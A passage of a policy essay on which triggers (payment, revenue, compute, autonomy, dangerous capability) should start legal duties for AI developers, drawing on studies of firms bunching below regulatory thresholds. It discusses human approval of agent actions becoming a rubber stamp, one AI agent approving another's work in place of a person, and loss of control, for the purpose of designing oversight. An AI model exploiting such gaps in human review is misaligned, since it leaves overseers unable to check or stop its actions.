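One of its case studies is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

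- The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos assessed the risk first and then decided how much autonomy to allow. A legal trigger would instead use autonomy as a sign of risk. This could mislead regulators, because Dayos's agent has the most autonomy where mistakes matter least.

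Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that compliance with the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it treats autonomy as only one factor among several and sets no level of autonomy at which duties begin. The American crash-reporting order is much more precise because it covers only driving, for which engineers had already agreed on a scale of automation.

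### A free agent with a bank account

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that takes instructions through chat apps and can do everyday tasks such as answering customers' enquiries. IMDA warns that OpenClaw's default settings are permissive and advises against using it unmodified in systems that handle financial transactions. By contrast, a system at Bank of Singapore reads clients' tax records and drafts memos on where their money came from. It cannot approve a client, and bank staff check its work.

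Suppose a family gives a free AI agent like OpenClaw access to its bank account to pay bills, while the bank pays a supplier $100,000 a year for an AI drafting system. Oversight triggered by payment would cover the supplier but not the agent. Yet the agent needs a limit on each transfer, approval for new recipients, a record of its actions and a way to stop it. The drafting system mainly needs honest claims about its accuracy and protection for clients' records. How much money an agent can spend is a better guide to these duties than how much its users pay for it.

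An autonomy trigger could also apply well before a sale. If Harrow's engineers let the model run experiments without approving each one, duties to log the model's actions and restrict its access could begin in month 5.

But autonomy is the wrong trigger for oversight of some other dangers. A chatbot that only answers questions could still explain how to make a biological weapon. Someone could also steal the weights of a model that has never acted without permission. Rules based on autonomy work best for preventing and investigating harmful actions by the system itself.

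### Who sets the level

When a manufacturer's intentions determine the level of autonomy, it can choose lighter duties by describing its product modestly. Tesla showed this by classifying its software as driver assistance. Companies can also misclassify systems by mistake. NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 systems as more automated ones, and more automated systems as Level 2. Independent certificates would help with AI agents if the certifier tested what the software prevents instead of relying on the developer's description.

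Users can change the level of autonomy after release. A regulator that classified Claude Code by its default settings would assume that someone approves each action, which is wrong for more than 40% of the most experienced users' sessions. Tencent's CodeBuddy also lets users and organisations choose looser permissions for low-risk projects. Duties that apply before release should therefore depend on the highest level the product allows. For incident reports, the actual setting matters more, so agents should record it, much as crash reports under the American order state whether a driving system was on before the crash. An agent's developer may still never hear of an incident on a customer's own computer, just as carmakers may not hear of crashes involving privately owned Level 2 cars.

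Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions a day. Reviewing each for a minute would take a programmer five hours, while clicking "approve" after four seconds would take 20 minutes. The records would show full human approval either way. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rejection rate could mean careless reviewers or a reliable agent, so an employer could insert a few deliberate mistakes to see whether anyone catches them.

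Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer, and that rules should focus on whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the number of requests reviewers would face supports its objection. Monitoring isn't enough for actions that take a second and can't be undone, such as deleting a database with no backup. Requiring approval only for those actions would give reviewers fewer requests and more reason to read them.

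The approval would also have to come from a person. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI agent, which makes sense for describing how agents work together. In a law, however, that definition would let Harrow put a coding agent at Level 1 by having a second agent approve everything it did, even if no employee reviewed its work.

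## Combining triggers and preventing avoidance

Every threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Economists call the clustering of companies just under a legal threshold *bunching*, and they use it to estimate how costly companies find the duties that apply above the threshold. Several such studies cover employment, tax and financial disclosure, but none covers AI developers.

### Forty-nine employees

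Between 1995 and 2007, a French company with 50 employees had to set up a works council to represent its staff, form a health and safety committee and share profits with workers. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from those years to estimate what these rules cost.

The method compares the number of companies of each size with the number expected without the rules. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size rises. In France, more companies than expected reported 49 employees or slightly fewer, and fewer than expected reported between 50 and 58. Above 58, the smooth decline resumed at a lower level, which suggests that companies that accepted the duties also employed fewer people than they otherwise would have.

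From these distortions, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages. The compliance cost of hiring a 50th employee was only about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay, yet it visibly affected company size. About 12% of companies with 49 employees had the same number two years running, compared with 4% of companies with 47. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

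Those figures are reliable only if companies report their size honestly. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted employees from payroll records instead of tax returns, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that reported fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Many companies had apparently kept hiring but left some of their workers out of the reported count.

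Under-reporting worked because officials and unions relied on the headcount companies put on their tax returns. That figure doesn't affect the tax bill, so inspectors rarely check it, but it is often the only one the public can see. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual headcount passed it.

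Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting was common, since France employed 2,190 inspectors and threatened heavy fines. They also obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their method depends more on the shortage of larger companies than on the spike. But misreporting could also distort some of their supporting evidence. They found unusually high investment per worker near the threshold, and a company that reports 49 workers when it has 52 will appear to invest 6% more per worker than it does.

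### American and Spanish companies

Some disclosure rules for publicly traded American companies depend on a company's *public float*, the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used annual filings from 1994 to 2018 to study thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies bunched below each threshold while the rule was in force, but not before it began or after it ended.

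These companies stayed below the thresholds mostly by borrowing money instead of raising it from shareholders, and they didn't change their operations. Too much debt is costly, so a company will do this only if it saves more on compliance than the extra debt costs. Ewens and colleagues estimated the compliance cost from the financing cost of a company that would be equally well off either way. They put the total cost of the rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value.

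Even so, the rules had a limited effect on whether companies went public. Together, the estimated costs explain only 7.4% of the fall in the rate of new listings after 2000. A threshold can therefore strongly influence companies close to it while having little effect on others.

The closest parallel to a revenue trigger is in Spain, where the tax authority monitors companies more strictly once they report more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found companies bunching below that figure. So companies can manipulate revenue too, even though they keep accounts.

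### Would AI developers do the same?

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. That is too few for a graph to show a spike just below a threshold, and a single company that avoided the threshold could matter more than a thousand French firms with 49 employees.

Frontier developers also grow too fast to stay below a revenue threshold for long. Xiao told Columbia Business School that companies will cross a threshold if the benefits outweigh the costs. Harrow's monthly revenue rises by about $2.8 million each month, so it would have to keep turning customers away to stay below a threshold, which would make little sense just to avoid writing a safety framework.

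Postponing when a company crosses the threshold is much cheaper. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and Harrow earns $550 million in its third year, about $61 million of it in December. If Harrow could move that month's income into January, perhaps by starting large contracts a few weeks later, its total would be $489 million. It would then become a large developer in month 49 instead of month 37, delaying its duties by a year.

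The FRONTIER Act largely removes that reward because each month it tests the past 36 months. Under that test, Harrow would gain only one month by moving a month's income.

A multi-year test can also make avoidance easier. Under a 2019 French law, a company counts as crossing a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it (France Stratégie, 2025). This protects a bakery that hires extra staff for one busy year. If California adopted the same rule for revenue, Harrow would not become a large developer until month 85. A fast-growing industry needs a test that adds up revenue over several years instead of requiring several consecutive years above the threshold.

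### Ways round a commercial trigger

Harrow could avoid a payment trigger by selling cloud storage for $20 a month and including its chatbot free. Lawmakers can prevent this by counting benefits other than payment, as American aviation rules and EU product law do. A short list of those benefits would be easier to apply than the FAA's test of what a pilot hoped to gain. It could cover advertising income, personal data used for training, and sales of any product that comes with the system.

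If duties began at general availability, Harrow would keep calling its service a "preview". A rule could instead apply once the public has access, whatever the label, or it could treat a preview as over after six months. The six months should be counted for the service as a whole. Otherwise, Harrow could restart the count by releasing "Preview 2" in month five.

Splitting the company into smaller ones is harder. In France, each part must keep separate accounts and show that it operates independently, so the owner gives up some control. Garicano and colleagues found a break at 50 employees even among companies that didn't belong to a group, so splitting can't be the main explanation. The break was smaller when they counted each group as one company, which suggests that some owners do split their companies.

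The usual remedy is to count affiliates. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act does this, but its definition covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would leave out a subsidiary that Harrow owned directly. A court might reject such an odd result, but Congress could fix the definition with a few words. The American securities rule that Ewens and colleagues quote, for example, covers control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries".

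Counting affiliates' revenue also covers a laboratory that earns nothing because its parent company sells the products, but it misses sales by a partner that doesn't control the laboratory. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of a laboratory and sells access to the laboratory's model. The laboratory reports little revenue, and the cloud company's sales don't count. The law could instead count all income from the model, whoever collects it.

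A large company could also avoid the heavier duties by paying another company to train its model. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue pays a small laboratory $400 million to build a frontier model. The laboratory's revenue is below California's threshold and the bank hasn't trained a model, so neither owes the heavier duties there. A rule could add the customer's revenue to the developer's when the customer pays for the training. It wouldn't need to cover customers who simply license an existing model, because the original developer already owes any duties that apply to that model.

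Changes after release raise a similar problem. In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson worries that a developer might have to update its safety report whenever a stranger, even an anonymous one, modifies its model. He proposes a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated outsiders create no new duties for the developer. That exemption is fair, but Harrow could then avoid new duties by hiring an outside contractor to make its riskiest changes. The exemption should not cover work that the developer commissions.

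### "Both", "either" and tiers

Lawmakers can combine two triggers by requiring both conditions or by accepting either. Requiring both covers fewer companies and starts their duties when the second condition is met rather than the first. Harrow passes 10^26 operations by the end of month 2 and takes its first payment in month 14, so its duties would begin in month 14 if the law required both conditions and in month 2 if it accepted either.

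The two tests also lead to different mistakes. Suppose ten companies are building dangerous models. A revenue condition misses three of them, and a spending condition misses two others. Requiring both conditions misses all five, while accepting either misses none. But accepting either also covers more harmless companies, since a company is included even if only one condition covers it by mistake.

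A "both" test is also easier to avoid, because a company only has to escape one condition. Suppose compliance would cost Harrow $20 million. Staying under the revenue condition would cost it $5 million in delayed contracts, and staying under the compute condition would cost it $300 million in sales lost by offering a weaker model. Under a "both" test, Harrow delays the contracts and saves $15 million. Under an "either" test, it would have to stay under both conditions, which would cost $305 million, so it complies.

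There are still good reasons to require both. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a later amendment that also required the training computation to cost at least $100 million, so that the bill wouldn't cover ordinary models as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price then halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. The compute threshold would in effect rise as prices fell, but unfortunately it would do so even if better methods were making dangerous models possible with less computation.

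Under an older American disclosure rule, either of two measures of size could end a company's exemption. From 1992, a company could file simpler reports if its revenue and its public float were both below $25 million. It lost the exemption once either figure had exceeded $25 million for two years in a row. A company with large sales therefore couldn't keep the exemption indefinitely just because it had few outside shareholders, and one unusually good year didn't change a company's status.

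Tiers add duties in steps, which reduces the reward for staying below any one threshold. A company may give up $10 million of business to avoid $12 million of yearly compliance costs that begin all at once, but it won't if the same costs begin in four steps of $3 million. Tiers don't eliminate bunching, which Ewens and colleagues found at all three of the thresholds they studied. But Garicano and colleagues note that Portugal, which has many size thresholds, has no clear pile-up of companies at one size.

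### When each trigger applies to Harrow

| Trigger | Month |
|---|---|
| EU compute notification | Before month 1 |
| American compute threshold | By the end of month 2 |
| Dangerous capability | From about month 4, if tests find one |
| Internal use | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5, if the model runs experiments without approval |
| Public access, paid or free | 10 |
| Number of users | After month 10, depending on growth |
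| First payment | 14 |
| FRONTIER Act's large tier | 21, if Harrow has spent $1 billion |
| California's revenue threshold | 37 |
| General availability | Whenever Harrow chooses, or never |

No trigger based on Harrow's income applies until the public has had the model for at least four months.

### Five cases

Harrow eventually sets off nearly every trigger, so it is a poor test of what each one misses. Five other cases differ more:

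- *Unreleased model*: Calder, the laboratory with no revenue, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model is very good at hacking and runs research experiments overnight without supervision.
- *Open-weight model*: a small company publishes a free "research release" trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. It is also very good at hacking.
- *Chatbot with ads*: an advertising company with $20 billion in revenue offers a free preview of a chatbot. It has 60 million users in the EU and only answers questions.
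- *Paid agent*: a start-up charges 20,000 people $200 a month for a preview of an agent that books travel and spends their money without asking. It runs on a model that the start-up licenses.
- *Narrow tool*: a start-up sells 300 shops a finished program that suggests how to file invoices, for $50 a month.

| Trigger | Unreleased model | Open-weight model | Chatbot with ads | Paid agent | Narrow tool |
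|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment by a user | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supply to the market, paid or free | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General availability | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 45 million users in the EU | No | Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capability | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
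| Use in the developer's own research | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Acts without approval | Yes | Depends on the user | No | Yes | No |

Only the invoice program, the least dangerous of the five systems, sets off the general-availability trigger. It also sets off the payment and supply triggers, because its maker is an ordinary business that sells finished software.

The chatbot earns money but doesn't set off the payment trigger, because the money comes from advertisers rather than users. The company's revenue meets the revenue threshold, but it would do so even if nobody used the chatbot. The agent can empty a customer's bank account, but it brings in $48 million a year, less than a tenth of California's threshold.

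The agent also has no dangerous capability in the usual sense. Booking flights is easy, and the risk comes from the customer allowing the agent to spend money. Its compute cell is marked "No" because the start-up didn't train a model. The company that supplied the model might well have duties of its own.

The open-weight model is as good at hacking as Calder's but falls below the American compute threshold, though the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover it. Nobody can count its users. Its developer also can't know how much autonomy it will have, because anyone who downloads it can connect it to tools and let it act alone.

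Both "Yes" answers for dangerous capability depend on somebody having tested the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad result triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Calder could avoid the trigger by never running a hacking test. A law should therefore require the tests on a fixed schedule and use spending or computation to determine who must run them.

No single trigger covers all five cases. A rule triggered by either payment or revenue would still miss both models that are good at hacking. A rule triggered by either supply or dangerous capability would cover all five, including the invoice program. Heavy duties for everyone would then be unreasonable, so the duties have to differ by trigger.

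### Matching duties to triggers

Payment should trigger duties that concern the purchase, such as refunds, warranties, clear billing and notice before a product is discontinued. Harrow would owe these duties from month 14. Free users lose no money if the chatbot shuts down, though they may still need time to save their work.

Public access should trigger requirements to publish a safety report, provide a way to complain, and notify the government when the system seriously harms someone. Harrow would have to meet these requirements from month 10. The requirement to report stolen weights or a loss of control has to start earlier, because both can happen before release.

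A model's capability should determine how well its developer must protect the weights and guard against misuse. But thieves could steal the weights before testing is finished, so a compute threshold should trigger basic protection during training. If tests in month 4 showed that Harrow's model was harmless, Harrow could relax its security. If they showed that it was good at hacking, Harrow would need stronger protection before its engineers began using it widely.

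Autonomy is a better trigger for requiring spending limits, records of the system's actions and a reliable way to stop it. These duties would apply to Calder's overnight experiments and the travel agent, but not to the chatbot. A large number of users is a good reason to study gradual harms such as emotional dependence, which might not show up among a few hundred testers.

Annual audits are expensive, so they suit companies that spend heavily on AI. Revenue can then determine the size of fines. A $1 million penalty could ruin the invoice start-up, while the advertising company earns that much in less than half an hour. A fine of 1% of yearly revenue would be $1,800 for the start-up and $200 million for the advertising company.

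Under this arrangement, the invoice start-up would have to provide refunds, submit a short safety report and report any serious accident. Calder, even with no customers, would have to maintain security, run regular tests, keep records of its model's actions and undergo an annual audit.

### One hundred and ninety-nine thresholds

So many triggers would make the law complicated, which has caused problems in France. Before the 2019 reform, French law had 199 thresholds based on the number of employees. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government called the system hard to read and a source of anxiety for people running companies. It blamed the variety of counting methods as well as the number of thresholds.

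Complexity also made avoidance easier. Askenazy and colleagues attribute much of the under-reporting to a legal headcount that was hard to calculate and that officials didn't check against payroll records. Some companies with exactly 50 employees seem to have ignored their duties because they wrongly believed the threshold was 51. When a threshold is this confusing, managers who avoid it deliberately can easily claim they made a mistake.

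AI law is exposed to the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could count training operations differently, for example by including or excluding failed runs. A model could then be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

The objection is a good reason to define each fact once and use that definition for every duty. Developers could report their spending, computation and number of users on a single form, and regulators could check it against payroll, tax and cloud-computing records. Most small companies would only need to say whether they charge for the system, whether outsiders can use it, and whether it acts without approval.

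Triggers that add little should also be left out, and general availability is the obvious one to drop. Systems have normally reached the public before they become generally available, so this trigger would add a definition to argue about without protecting anyone sooner.
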